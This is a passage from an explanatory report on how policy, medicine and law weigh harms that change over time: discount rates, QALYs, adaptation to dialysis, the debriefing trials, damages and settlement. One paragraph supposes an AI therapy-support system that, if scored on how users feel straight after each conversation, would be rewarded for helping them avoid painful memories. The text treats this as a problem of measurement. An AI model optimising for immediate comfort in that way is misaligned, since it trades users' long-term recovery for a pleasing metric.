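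If they are right, the long-run standard depends partly on a judgement about experience, so it is strongest where evidence shows that the later effects are large. In the baker's case, they are not large. Her total gain over 14 weeks is 2 points, and she would ask on the day if $\beta$ were above 0.75.

### How governments count duration

Governments that compare policies have to quantify how much the duration of an effect matters. The UK Treasury's 2021 wellbeing guidance uses the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The guidance values a WELLBY at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. A policy that raises a thousand people's satisfaction by half a point for two years produces 1,000 WELLBYs, as does a policy that raises their satisfaction by a quarter of a point for four years.

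Clark and colleagues estimated yearly losses on this scale, so adding them up gives a rough count of WELLBYs. Over five years, a man loses 3.64 WELLBYs from unemployment, valued at about £47,000, and 1.50 from the death of his wife, valued at about £19,500. But after five years, widowers in that study were about 0.3 points above their usual level. If they stayed there for another five, the gain would cancel the earlier loss, and a ten-year appraisal would show roughly no net loss from a wife's death.

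Ten years is a realistic evaluation horizon. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for assessing policies, suggested it as a working assumption for the appraisal period of many policies, with up to 60 years for buildings and infrastructure. The appraisal period is the time over which officials count costs and benefits, so it is an evaluation horizon in the sense used here.

Within that period, officials discount later effects. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), published in February, builds the annual rate from two parts:

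$$r=\rho+\mu g=1.5\%+1.0\times 2.0\%=3.5\%.$$

The first part, $\rho$, consists of 0.5% for society's impatience and 1% for the risk of a catastrophe. The second part reflects the expectation that people will be richer later and so will benefit less from an extra pound. It is expected growth in consumption, $g$, multiplied by $\mu$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the February guidance, the rate falls to 3% after year 30 and to 2.5% after year 75, because its components become less certain.

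The Treasury's headline discount rate is now 3%, down from 3.5%. Parashuraman of Reuters reported on 4 September 2026 that the Treasury would make the cut to assess long-term projects more fairly, and University of York (2026) confirms the change. The cut followed an independent review, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026). A benefit of £1,000 that arrives in 30 years is worth £356 today at the old rate and £412 at the new one.

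For effects on health and life, the February guidance uses a starting discount rate of 1.5%. It leaves out the growth component because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. The same reasoning seems to apply to WELLBYs, which measure satisfaction rather than money. Kahneman and colleagues would also remove the 0.5% for impatience, since they see no reason for a feeling to matter less because it comes later. The Treasury partly agrees for appraisals of more than 50 years, where it asks officials to repeat the calculation without the impatience component and explain the difference.

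These rates matter for railways and hospitals but make almost no difference in the baker's case. An annual rate of 3% corresponds to a weekly discount factor of about 0.9994, far above the 0.904 at which the candid answer starts to score higher than the reassuring one. For effects that unfold over months, the length of the appraisal period matters much more than the discount rate.

### When neither choices nor feelings are enough

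Loewenstein and Ubel argue that neither decision utility nor experienced utility should be the sole standard for policy. They object to relying on choices alone because people mispredict what will make them happy, act on impulse and tend to accept the default option. An evaluator who assumes that people always choose what is best for them cannot count any of these choices as a mistake, or count a policy that helps people avoid them as an improvement.

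They argue against measuring welfare by feelings because adaptation can make a serious condition look almost harmless, as the moods of dialysis patients showed. Yet the patients still want their health back. When researchers asked colostomy patients to imagine having ten years to live, the median patient would have given up 18 months of that time to have normal bowels again. In another study, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

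Loewenstein and Ubel checked several versions of an argument that a defender of experienced utility could make, that better measurement would reveal the missing unhappiness. In one study, they asked people with Parkinson's disease how satisfied they were with life. Half knew the call came from their clinic, while the others thought it was a general survey. Average answers were the same, so the patients didn't seem to be overstating their satisfaction to the clinic. In another study, patients with diabetes or emphysema and healthy people rated those illnesses along with 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia. The patients rated their own illness as milder than healthy people did, but the two groups rated the other circumstances similarly, so the gap wasn't explained by patients using the scale differently.

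Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that the adaptation is real and that people care about more than their feelings. People also value meaning and the range of things they are able to do, which the economist Amartya Sen makes central to welfare. They care about how their lives end, too, out of proportion to how long the ending lasts. In one study, people said how much healthy life they would give up for better care in their last month, such as less pain or more support for their family. Three-quarters would give up some, and the median among all respondents was more than seven months for a single improvement. Adler (2013) similarly considers happiness surveys poor evidence of whether people have what they prefer, because people can have preferences about things outside their own minds, which a measure of mental states can miss.

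The best reply is that the patients' trade-offs may contain the same error as many forecasts of feelings. The question makes a patient focus on her colostomy, so her answer could exaggerate how much it affects her life. Loewenstein and Ubel partly answer this. People they asked to think about how their feelings had faded after past events expected a better quality of life with a disability, but the exercise had no significant effect on how much life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid it. However, these people were only imagining a disability, and the questions still directed their attention to it. The reply is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 18 months. It is a weaker objection to the study of dying, where people may care about having their family with them for reasons other than how it feels.

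Loewenstein and Ubel propose combining the two standards by having individuals make their own decisions after learning how people in each situation actually feel. For public decisions such as health spending, a random sample of citizens could hear the same evidence and deliberate. Informing people is difficult, however. In another study, participants chose between two operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the other 20% died. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with one of four complications, such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhoea. More than 90% of participants preferred each complication to death, but most chose the first operation.

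Better information might correct that choice, but it can't settle every conflict between the two standards, because the colostomy patients already knew what life with a colostomy felt like.

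## How does medicine measure outcomes that change as patients adapt?

Health services often ask patients to describe their condition and members of the public, most of whom have never lived with it, to judge how bad it is. This stops adaptation from hiding a loss, but healthy people tend to expect illness to feel worse than it does. Relying on patients alone is also a problem, because both their feelings and their use of a rating scale can change over the years, and their answers don't show which has changed.

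### Quality-adjusted life years

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life in full health. Health economists give each state of health a utility, which is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. They multiply it by the time a patient spends in that state and add up the results:

$$Q=\sum_i u_i t_i.$$

Two years at a utility of 0.5 followed by three years at 0.8 make 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 QALYs.

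Researchers usually derive the utilities from people's choices. In one common method, people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in the state in question. An answer of seven gives the state a utility of 0.7. The colostomy patients who would have given up 18 months out of ten years therefore gave their own condition a utility of 0.85.

Quality-of-life ratings depend on who gives them. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Suppose a hospital can afford only one of two programmes. The first keeps ten people with kidney failure alive on dialysis for a year when they would otherwise have died. The second gives ten people already on dialysis a year in full health.

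| Programme | QALYs gained, patients' value | QALYs gained, healthy people's value |
|---|---|---|
| A year on dialysis instead of death, for ten people | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| A year in full health instead of on dialysis, for ten people | 4.4 | 6.1 |

Patients rate life on dialysis higher than healthy people do. Using the patients' rating makes an extra year on dialysis worth more, but it also makes a cure worth less, because patients have less to gain from no longer needing dialysis. Neither group's rating is therefore better for sick people in every case.

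NICE, the body that assesses whether new treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service in England, wants patients to report their own quality of life and a representative sample of the UK public to value the health states they report. Patients complete a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D, on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A patient who can no longer walk will still report a problem with mobility even if she has become content, so the questionnaire records the loss. But adaptation can affect the score through the question on anxiety and depression.

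NICE has adopted a new UK set of public values for the version of the questionnaire with five possible answers to each question, replacing a set for the version with three. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, reports that NICE confirmed the change on 27 August 2026. The new values are based on the preferences of 1,200 people, according to slides for a NICE board meeting (NICE, 2025).

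Lamb expects treatments that prolong life to look more cost-effective under the new values, and treatments that only improve its quality to look less so. NICE reported in its consultation that, among the medicines researchers had analysed, the cost per QALY rose by an average of 59% for those that only improve quality of life. A rise of that size would take a treatment from £25,000 per QALY to nearly £40,000, which is above both values that NICE asks companies to use for a QALY (£25,000 and £35,000). The pattern resembles the dialysis example, and is what one would expect if the new values place many illnesses closer to full health than the old ones did.

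NICE requires a time horizon long enough to capture every important difference in costs or outcomes between the treatments, rather than a fixed number of years. The horizon must be a lifetime if the treatments differ in how long patients survive, or if a benefit lasts for the rest of a patient's life. A shorter horizon is acceptable if survival is the same and the other differences end fairly soon. A comparison like the STICH trial of heart surgery, in which survival began to differ only after years, would therefore need a lifetime horizon.

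Few trials follow patients for life, so companies have to extrapolate. NICE asks them to model several possible futures, including one in which the benefit ends when the treatment does. A lifetime horizon therefore includes late effects but relies partly on assumptions instead of measurements.

The QALY also assumes that a given health state is equally bad in its first month and its tenth year. NICE allows companies to present evidence that this assumption fails in a particular case. If it fails because people adapt, the improvement can affect the calculation only when patients start answering the questionnaire differently.

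### What dialysis patients feel and what people expect

The gap between 0.56 and 0.39 has two possible explanations. Healthy people may overestimate how bad dialysis is, or patients may describe their lives as better than they are. Riis and colleagues tried to distinguish between these by measuring mood as it happened. They gave handheld computers to 49 patients, who had been on dialysis for an average of 3.3 years, and to 49 healthy people of similar age, education, sex and race. For a week, the devices beeped at random moments, usually once every 90 minutes, and prompted participants to rate how they had felt just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

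| Average mood (−2 to 2) | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate of a typical week, given afterwards | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The difference in measured mood was not statistically significant, and with samples of this size the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about 0.3 points. The healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about a full point, enough to make an average week unpleasant. The patients similarly misjudged the effect of health. They thought they would have been about half a point happier if their kidneys had never failed, which would have made them happier than the healthy people were. Evidently, living with a condition doesn't teach people how much they have adapted to it.

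Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the sample might have left out the most miserable. To check, Riis and colleagues asked patients who had declined about their average mood, and their answers averaged 0.74, much like the participants'. Everyone in the study had been on dialysis for at least three months, so the results don't cover the first weeks, and patients who had already died could not be included. The study supports the view that healthy people exaggerate the long-run effect of dialysis on mood, though patients care about more than mood.

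### When the same answer means something else

Riis and colleagues could not rule out that patients and healthy people used the scale differently. A patient who has had much worse days may call an afternoon "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it "slightly pleasant". They doubted this explained their result, partly because an earlier study had found a larger gap between patients and healthy people on scales with clearly defined points.

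Changes of this kind within one person are known as response shift. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz gave the standard account in 1999, with three forms:

- **Recalibration** is a change in a person's internal standard. After a kidney stone, someone may give a 4 to a backache that she would once have given a 7.
- **Reprioritisation** is a change in what matters to her. A keen runner who can no longer run may come to care more about her friends, and so rate her life highly again.
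- **Reconceptualisation** is a change in what she takes the question to be about. "Good health" may once have meant being fit and now mean staying out of hospital.

Researchers usually look for recalibration with the then-test. At follow-up, the patient rates how she is now and, looking back, how she was at the start. Suppose she rated her energy at 6 out of 10 before her illness and rates it at 6 again a year later. These two ratings show no change. But if she now rates her energy before the illness at 8, the then-test estimates a loss of two points, assuming she used the same standard for both follow-up ratings.

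That theory works only if she remembers her earlier energy correctly. Geoffrey Norman argued in 2003 that people often infer a past state from how they feel now and how much they believe they must have changed, rather than recalling it. A patient who assumes that illness has drained her would then rate her earlier energy an 8 even if her standard had never moved, so both explanations produce the same ratings.

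In the dialysis study, at the end of just one week, patients accurately recalled their average mood for that week as 0.70, but healthy people recalled theirs as 0.60 when it had been 0.83. If illness changes how people remember, researchers can't assume that recall errors will cancel out when they compare sick people with healthy ones, or one person before and after falling ill. The errors could well be larger after a year.

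Researchers also disagree about whether response shift is a measurement error. Peter Ubel, Yvette Peeters and Dylan Smith proposed in 2010 that the field drop the term because it covers both recalibration, which distorts measurement, and changes in what people value, which may really improve their lives. For example, a runner who comes to care more about her friends may have a better life than she had while she was mourning her running, and "correcting" her answer would remove a true improvement.

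In 2021, a working group led by Antoine Vanier proposed a revised definition, under which response shift occurs when a change in scores is not fully explained by a change in what the questionnaire is meant to measure. Whether a higher score is an error therefore depends on the questionnaire's purpose. A higher score from someone who has merely lowered her expectations is an error if the questionnaire is meant to measure how far she can walk. But if it is meant to measure how satisfied she is with her life, and she no longer cares about long walks, the higher score is correct.

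The definition is more useful than a general ruling either way because it requires evaluators to say in advance what they are measuring. It also explains why one late score is poor evidence about harm. The runner's satisfaction, her ability to run and the standard she uses to judge both may have changed in different directions. To find out which changed, an evaluator needs separate questions, and preferably some measures that don't depend on a rating scale, such as how far she can walk in six minutes.

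### The debriefing trials

In the 1980s and 1990s, many hospitals and emergency services offered psychological debriefing to people who had just been through a disaster or an accident. In a session of about an hour, the person went over what had happened, expressed their feelings about it and learned which reactions were common. Debriefing was meant to relieve distress and prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people keep reliving an event, avoid reminders of it and remain constantly on edge.

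*Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* (Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues, 1997) randomly assigned 133 adults with burns to debriefing or no intervention. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD, against 9% of the others. *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma* (Bisson, 2000) gives slightly different figures for 103 patients who completed the study, and shows how the gap developed. The symptom score in the table covers intrusive memories and avoidance, with higher scores being worse.

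| Time | PTSD, debriefed | PTSD, not debriefed | Symptom score, debriefed | Symptom score, not debriefed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the burn | not assessed | not assessed | 16.3 | 15.4 |
| 3 months | 21% | 15% | 20.4 | 16.2 |
| 13 months | 26% | 11% | 19.5 | 9.6 |

At three months, the groups did not clearly differ on either measure. The gap then widened, mainly because the patients who were not debriefed improved while the debriefed patients changed little. Of the 20 people who had PTSD at 13 months, eight had developed it since the three-month interview, so a trial that ended at three months would have missed those eight cases.

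By chance, the debriefed group had been in worse accidents. Their burns covered 6.3% of the body on average, against 4.2% in the control group, and a quarter of the group had been in accidents that injured other people too, against 4% of the controls. When Bisson took the size of the burn and the initial symptoms into account, debriefing no longer had a clear effect on the later symptom score. The difference in PTSD at 13 months could also have been due to chance in this smaller sample (p = 0.086). There is no sign in the trial that debriefing helped, but we can't conclude from it that debriefing caused the harm.

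A second trial followed people for longer. *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, 2000) returned to 106 people who had been in hospital after a crash, about half of whom had received an hour's debriefing, mostly within two days. At four months, the trial had found no evidence of a benefit and some hints of harm. At three years, the debriefed patients had more psychiatric symptoms, pain, money troubles and difficulty in everyday life than the others. One in five of them reported major chronic health problems, compared with about one in thirty of the others.

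These results also need some caution because only 61 of the 106 patients took part at three years, and the debriefed patients had more serious arm and leg injuries. After Mayou and colleagues adjusted for injuries, the differences in pain and everyday functioning remained clear, but those in psychiatric symptoms and physical recovery became borderline.

The extra pain and poorer physical recovery among debriefed patients did not depend on how distressed they had been at first. But debriefed patients had worse intrusive memories and avoidance only if they had been among the most distressed at the outset. Highly distressed patients who weren't debriefed improved until their scores were about the same as everybody else's, while those who were debriefed still had marked symptoms three years later. The follow-up included only 17 highly distressed patients, but the difference between the debriefed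 and the others had already been visible at four months. The longer follow-up confirmed this harm, but an evaluator could have seen it early by looking separately at the people most at risk.

A later trial, *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, had similar results. It compared emotional debriefing, educational debriefing and no debriefing in 236 survivors of recent trauma, and reports no overall difference in PTSD symptoms over six months. But among people who were highly agitated at the start, those who had been encouraged to express their emotions had more symptoms at six weeks than those who had no debriefing.

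*Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) pooled the trials and found the same pattern, but more weakly. The difference in symptoms, measured in standard deviations, was 0.11 at one to four months, 0.26 at six to thirteen months and 0.17 at three years, where positive numbers mean that debriefed people were worse off. Only the middle figure was statistically distinguishable from zero, and only barely (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.50). A longer follow-up therefore changed the verdict from "no clear effect" to "possibly harmful". This is less than a full reversal from benefit to harm, but it was enough for Rose and colleagues to conclude that compulsory debriefing should stop.

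The sharper conflict is between people's symptoms and their opinions of debriefing. In the burn trial, 16 of the roughly 30 patients who gave an opinion called their debriefing "definitely useful", but those who found it useful did no better than those who didn't. In 2000, Ingrid Carlier and colleagues reported that Dutch police officers were highly satisfied with their debriefings but had no fewer symptoms six months later than colleagues who had not been debriefed.

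Such opinions may be sincere. Someone may value an hour of kind attention for its own sake. She also can't know how she would have felt without it, and because most people improve after a trauma, she can easily credit the session with a recovery that would have happened anyway. A service that judged debriefing by its users' ratings would therefore have kept offering it. Only a control group can show how people recover without the sessions.

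### When distress comes before the benefit

In exposure therapy for PTSD, patients also relive what happened to them. In one version, prolonged exposure, a patient repeatedly describes the traumatic memory aloud, in the present tense, in sessions over about three months. Between sessions she listens to recordings of herself and visits safe places she has been avoiding. This is often very upsetting at the time. The therapy is meant to teach her that the memory can't hurt her and that her fear will subside without her having to run away from it.

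In 2010, Mark Powers and colleagues combined 13 trials and found that the average treated patient had fewer symptoms at the end of treatment than 86% of patients in the comparison groups. An evaluator who looked only at distress during an early session would have rejected one of the most effective treatments for the disorder.

Patients do not have to get worse before they get better, though. Edna Foa and colleagues (2002) followed 76 women with chronic PTSD as they began to describe their memories in therapy. About one in ten had a definite rise in PTSD symptoms, and about one in five had a definite rise in anxiety. These women benefited as much from the treatment as the others and were no more likely to drop out. For most patients, the distress was limited to the sessions and did not last through the fortnight.

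Clinicians therefore can't use early distress to tell a useful treatment from a harmful one. Debriefing and exposure therapy both stir up painful memories, but exposure leads to recovery and debriefing may delay it. The treatments differ in timing and repetition. In the burn trial, people had a single debriefing session, averaging 45 minutes, about six days after the injury, whether or not they would have developed PTSD. Exposure therapy is for people who already have the disorder, and it continues until the fear has had time to fade. Mayou and colleagues speculate that going over the event so early interferes with normal recovery or makes people brood on it, but they had no direct evidence for either.

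An AI system that supported people between therapy sessions would face the same problem. If its developers scored it on how users felt straight after each conversation, the scoring would reward it for helping them avoid their memories. Scoring it on a willingness to cause distress would be no better, because the case for accepting distress in exposure therapy rests on evidence from controlled trials about what happens months later.

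### What patients say later about compulsory admission

People admitted to a psychiatric hospital against their will often object at the time. If they later agree that the admission was right, it will look much better in a late evaluation than in an early one. It is hard to establish how many later agree, because studies lose track of so many of them.

Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2009), in *Patients' Views and Readmissions 1 Year After Involuntary Hospitalisation*, began with 1,570 involuntary patients in England. They interviewed half of them in the first week and managed to reinterview about half of those after a year. Of those reinterviewed, 40% thought their admission had been justified.

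That 40% describes only a quarter of the people admitted. If everyone the researchers missed disapproved, the true figure would be about 10%, and if they all approved, it would be about 85%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range is too wide for the 40% to be strong evidence by itself. The missing patients might include people who had recovered and moved on, as well as people who wanted nothing more to do with psychiatry. Patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve a year later, so losing the dissatisfied ones would inflate the approval rate.

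In a larger study published in 2010, Priebe and colleagues examined the same kind of question in 11 European countries. After one month, between 39% and 71% of patients, depending on the country, thought their admission had been right. After three months, the range was 46% to 86%. Approval seems to grow in the first months, though here too some patients dropped out between interviews. The large differences between countries suggest that approval depends on how hospitals treat people as well as on how much time has passed.

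William Gardner and colleagues measured patients' beliefs about whether they needed hospitalization separately from their feelings about being coerced, which a single rating would combine. For *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), they interviewed 433 American patients, both voluntary and involuntary, within two days of admission, and about six in ten of them again some weeks after discharge. Of the 64 reinterviewed patients who had at first denied needing hospital treatment, 33 now said they had needed it. But patients who had felt coerced at admission still felt that they had been coerced, and were not grateful for it, even when they had come to believe they needed to be in hospital.

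## How do courts and statutes decide how far ahead to look?

A court that compensates someone for a lasting injury usually considers the rest of her life, but it estimates the harm only once, at judgment. Researchers could go back to psychiatric patients after a year and find that some had changed their minds about being admitted, whereas a judge has to set damages for decades that haven't happened yet, and in most cases nobody can correct the amount later. Legislators have made exceptions, mainly for distinct events such as an amputation. Those exceptions are poorly suited to harm that builds up gradually, as it might over months of conversations with a chatbot.

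### One payment for the rest of a life

Under the traditional English rule, an injured person receives one lump sum. She can't sue again if she gets worse, and the defendant can't reclaim anything if she recovers. This settles the matter for both sides, but the court has to forecast how long she will live, what care she will need and what she would have earned without the injury.

Courts award damages for an uncertain future event in proportion to its probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the claimant's injured leg will eventually need amputating, at a further cost of £300,000. The court can add £30,000 to her award. That is right on average, but the one claimant in ten who loses the leg receives £270,000 too little, and the other nine receive £30,000 too much.

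The court must also allow for the fact that she can invest money she receives early. Mahmood (2024), in *Personal Injury Discount Rate*, describes the discount rate used for this as the return that claimants could reasonably expect from investing their lump sums. It applies to future financial losses, such as earnings and care. If she loses $L$ pounds at the end of each year for $n$ years and the rate is $r$, the lump sum is

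$$L\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{(1+r)^k}.$$

The rate is measured after inflation, so it is negative when ministers expect cautious investments to lose purchasing power. For a loss of £10,000 a year over 40 years, the successive rates in England and Wales give very different awards:

| Rate | In force | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2001 to 2017 | £251,000 |
| −0.75% | 2017 to 2019 | £469,000 |
| −0.25% | 2019 to January 2025 | £421,000 |
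| +0.5% | since 11 January 2025 | £362,000 |

As Lord Chancellor, Mahmood announced the current rate of 0.5% in December 2024. The change from −0.25% cut this claimant's award by about £59,500, or 14%, although her injury and needs were the same.

This rate has a different purpose from the Treasury's 3%. A court only needs to know how fast the claimant's money will grow, and it isn't supposed to treat her care in year 30 as less important than her care in year 1. If the court used 3%, she would receive about £231,000. If her investments then earned 0.5%, the money would run out in the twenty-fifth year.

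The 40 years are also a guess. If she spends the £362,000 as planned and dies after ten years, her heirs get about £278,000. If she lives for fifty years, the money runs out ten years before she dies.

### Ways of looking again

Under the Damages Act 1996, a court can avoid guessing her lifespan by ordering periodical payments, which means the defendant pays a yearly sum for as long as she lives. This also spares her the investment risk. But she depends on the defendant or its insurer being able to pay for decades, so the court must first check that the payments are reasonably secure. The consent order in *Wilfred Walker v Jake Smith*, a 2021 case in the National Archives' collection, records that the judge had done so.

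That order also included provisional damages. Section 32A of the Senior Courts Act 1981 allows them in personal injury cases where there is a chance that the claimant will "develop some serious disease or suffer some serious deterioration" because of the original wrong. The court first awards damages on the assumption that this won't happen. If it does, the claimant can return for more. In the amputation example, she would give up the extra £30,000 now and claim the full £300,000 if she lost the leg.

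In *Chewings v Williams & Anor* (2009), the parties had agreed on damages of £160,000, and the judge had to decide whether the claimant could seek more if his right leg was amputated below the knee within five years. Allowing this would have extended the period for assessing harm to five years, but only for that one event.

This arrangement suits an amputation, because nobody can dispute whether it has happened, but it doesn't suit slow deterioration. In *Willson v Ministry of Defence* (1991), a man with an injured ankle faced a risk of arthritis. The judge refused provisional damages for it because arthritis would be the ordinary progression of the injury, with no clear event to trigger a second claim. Courts have to include compensation for that kind of decline in the original award.

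The same difficulty arose in 2026, in *Lynch v Princess Alexandra Hospital*. Guildhall Chambers' *Provisional damages and the need for a clear cut event* (2026) describes the claimant as a 25-year-old woman whose hip disorder doctors had missed at birth. She had already had a hip replacement and might need various operations over the rest of her life. She asked for the right to return to court if any of a broad list of implant complications caused a serious deterioration lasting more than six months. 1 Crown Office Row's *Provisional damages* (2026) reports that the judge did not grant the order.

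Under the procedural rules published by the Ministry of Justice, a claimant who has received a provisional award may apply for further damages only once for each disease or type of deterioration named in the order. If a named condition worsens in stages, she has to choose when to apply, and so must predict how it will progress, as the court originally had to.

Some injuries don't show until long after the wrong. In *Cartledge v E. Jopling & Sons* (1963), steelworkers had inhaled dust that slowly scarred their lungs. The House of Lords held that the time limit for suing had started when the damage occurred, even though the men couldn't have known about it, so their claims had expired before they could bring them. Parliament changed the law the same year. Under the Limitation Act 1980, the usual three-year limit for personal injury claims can start when the claimant learns, or should have learned,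 that she has a significant injury and that it resulted from the defendant's conduct. A worker who develops cancer thirty years after breathing in asbestos can still sue. The later start lets courts hear claims about slow harm, but the claimant must still prove what caused it after records have vanished and witnesses have died.

### Should damages shrink when people adapt?

Many American courts also award damages for lost enjoyment of life, often called hedonic damages, when an injured person can no longer take part in and enjoy ordinary activities. These are usually awarded in addition to damages for physical pain. If most injured people regain much of their earlier happiness, a jury that imagines a ruined life may award too much.

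In *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability*, Bagenstos and Schlanger (2007) propose abolishing hedonic damages for disability. They would keep compensation for physical pain, medical care, equipment, personal assistance and the opportunities that society closes to disabled people. They think total awards might stay the same or even rise, because courts often don't award compensation for some of these things now.

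Bagenstos and Schlanger argue that jurors, most of whom aren't disabled, expect disability to feel worse than it does, just as healthy people did when they guessed at the moods of dialysis patients. A trial makes this error more likely by keeping everyone's attention on the injury. They cite a case in which an escalator had severed three of a six-year-old boy's toes. Despite extensive evidence that he was happy, the jurors and appeal judges treated his enjoyment of life as seriously damaged.

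Bagenstos and Schlanger also argue that the awards can cause harm. When a court pays someone for having a less enjoyable life, it endorses the view that disability is a tragedy and draws attention away from the barriers that other people could remove. The claimant has to describe her life as diminished, often during the months when she feels worst, and may come to believe it. They compare her with people who become convinced they can't work after spending a long time proving it to the benefits system. The analogy is plausible, but it doesn't measure how testimony affects adaptation.

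Bagenstos and Schlanger answer the objection that lower damages would make companies less careful by citing the standard economic theory of deterrence, under which a company should pay for the harm it actually causes. The measure of that harm can depend on when a person is asked. She might demand an enormous sum before an accident to accept a disability, but need much less afterwards to feel that the defendant had compensated her for her loss of enjoyment. Bagenstos and Schlanger concede that either amount could count as the "actual harm" and that choosing between them is a question of policy. They choose the later one because they see no value in a law that endorses non-disabled people's dread of disability.

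Their hardest case is a gifted amateur pianist who loses her hands. She may never replace the joy of playing, yet they would award her nothing for losing it. They defend this on the grounds that courts have no principled way to separate exceptional pleasures from ordinary ones such as gardening, and that the law already leaves many real losses uncompensated. They admit that their rule would be paternalistic towards people who sincerely find that disability has spoiled their enjoyment of life.

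Swedloff and Huang (2010), in *Tort Damages and the New Science of Happiness*, think the evidence is too weak to support such reforms. They point out that longer studies found only modest recovery from some disabilities, and that people don't adapt well to conditions that keep getting worse. They also say people don't adapt to bereavement or divorce, which goes too far because the panel evidence on both is mixed. But their doubts about disability are enough to undermine a rule that assumes nearly full recovery.

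Swedloff and Huang also ask why a court should count only how the claimant feels after adapting. In their example, a woman's pain and suffering just after an injury are worth $1 million, and the loss of skiing and writing is worth another $1 million. Her suffering later fades to nothing. A court that looked only at her final state would award nothing for that suffering. They say that if happiness is the measure, damages should cover the whole loss from the injury until she has fully recovered. This is the cumulative harm defined earlier, with the end of adaptation as the horizon.

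The sum depends heavily on whether adaptation is complete. Suppose her loss starts at 0.41 points of life satisfaction and shrinks steadily to 0.20 over three years, in line with Oswald and Powdthavee's estimates for moderate disability. If it then stays at 0.20, the total over 40 years is about 8.3 point-years, almost 90% of which comes after the third year. If she instead recovers fully in three years, the total is about 0.6, so a court that treated half a recovery as a full one would miss more than 90% of her loss.

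Judging injuries after people have adapted to them would also be awkward in court. Swedloff and Huang suggest that defendants would have to bring evidence of how happy the claimant was before the accident. The claimant might also have a duty to speed up her adaptation, just as injured people already have a duty to limit their financial losses.

Their last objection is that hedonic damages are badly named, because courts often award them for things a person can no longer do. In 1961, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court agreed that a jury had given too little to a man who had lost his senses of taste and smell and been permanently disfigured. Other claimants have received damages because they could no longer dance, garden or have children. On this view, the pianist should be compensated for what she has lost, however cheerful she becomes.

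In *Pain and suffering awards* (2008), Ubel and Loewenstein reject feelings as the sole standard for damages, as they do for policy. They argue that awards should be larger than feelings alone would justify. They would divide the calculation into three judgments and give each to the group best able to make it, instead of having one jury make all three.

This seems the better way to set damages, because a claimant doesn't have to be miserable to receive them. But it doesn't solve the problem of how lawyers portray her. To address that, Bloom and Miller (2011), in *Blindsight*, would keep hedonic damages but give disabled people a more active part in the case and have lawyers stop describing their clients as "less than whole".

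### What a two-year wait does to a settlement

Most claims never reach a jury, so when someone settles can matter more than any rule about trials. Buccafusco, Bronsteen and Masur (2008), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Settlement of Civil Lawsuits*, begin with the standard economic account of settlement. If a claimant has a 50% chance of winning $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000, then on average she would gain $40,000 from a trial and the defendant would lose $60,000. Both are therefore better off with any settlement between those amounts.

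People also turn down settlement offers that seem unfair, and their sense of what is fair can change. An American federal case that goes to trial typically takes about two years from filing. Buccafusco and colleagues imagine a woman who loses a limb and at first thinks she needs $280,000 to compensate her for her pain and suffering. Two years later, having partly adapted, she thinks $140,000 would be enough. A defendant willing to pay $200,000 can now settle with her, even though a jury would probably award the same amount as before.

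Buccafusco and colleagues derive three predictions, which they didn't test. Claimants should lower their demands more after injuries that people adapt to, such as reduced mobility, than after recurring migraines. Cases about the first kind of injury should therefore settle more often. They should also be more likely to settle the longer the wait for trial, after allowing for legal costs and for what each side learns in the meantime.

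Two critics give good reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Swedloff (2008), in *Accounting for Happiness in Civil Settlements*, notes that a lawsuit keeps reminding the claimant of her injury and that her lawyer may tell her early on what she is "entitled" to. Legal limits on damages can also cancel the effect. If she values her loss at $5 million and the law allows at most $1 million, her valuation would have to fall by more than 80% before she would accept less than the maximum. Huang (2008), in *Emotional Adaptation and Lawsuit Settlements*, adds that many people sue because they want an apology, an explanation or justice, and feeling happier doesn't satisfy those wishes. Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur (2009), in *Describing the Effect of Adaptation on Settlement*, replied that both critics had mischaracterised many of their arguments.

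Huang also asks whether defence lawyers should plan their tactics around adaptation. If the prediction is right, an insurer can save money by waiting. A lower demand after two years might mean that the claimant sees her future more accurately. It could also leave her uncompensated for two bad years that she no longer feels strongly about. Swedloff (2014), in *The Trouble With Happiness*, argues more broadly that data on happiness can't justify changes to legal institutions without a theory of what those institutions are for. The fall from $280,000 to $140,000 illustrates this, because the figures alone don't show which of her two valuations the law should respect.

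### Gradual harm in AI law

Compensation comes after an injury, but regulators can also try to prevent one. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if a system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to cause it. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

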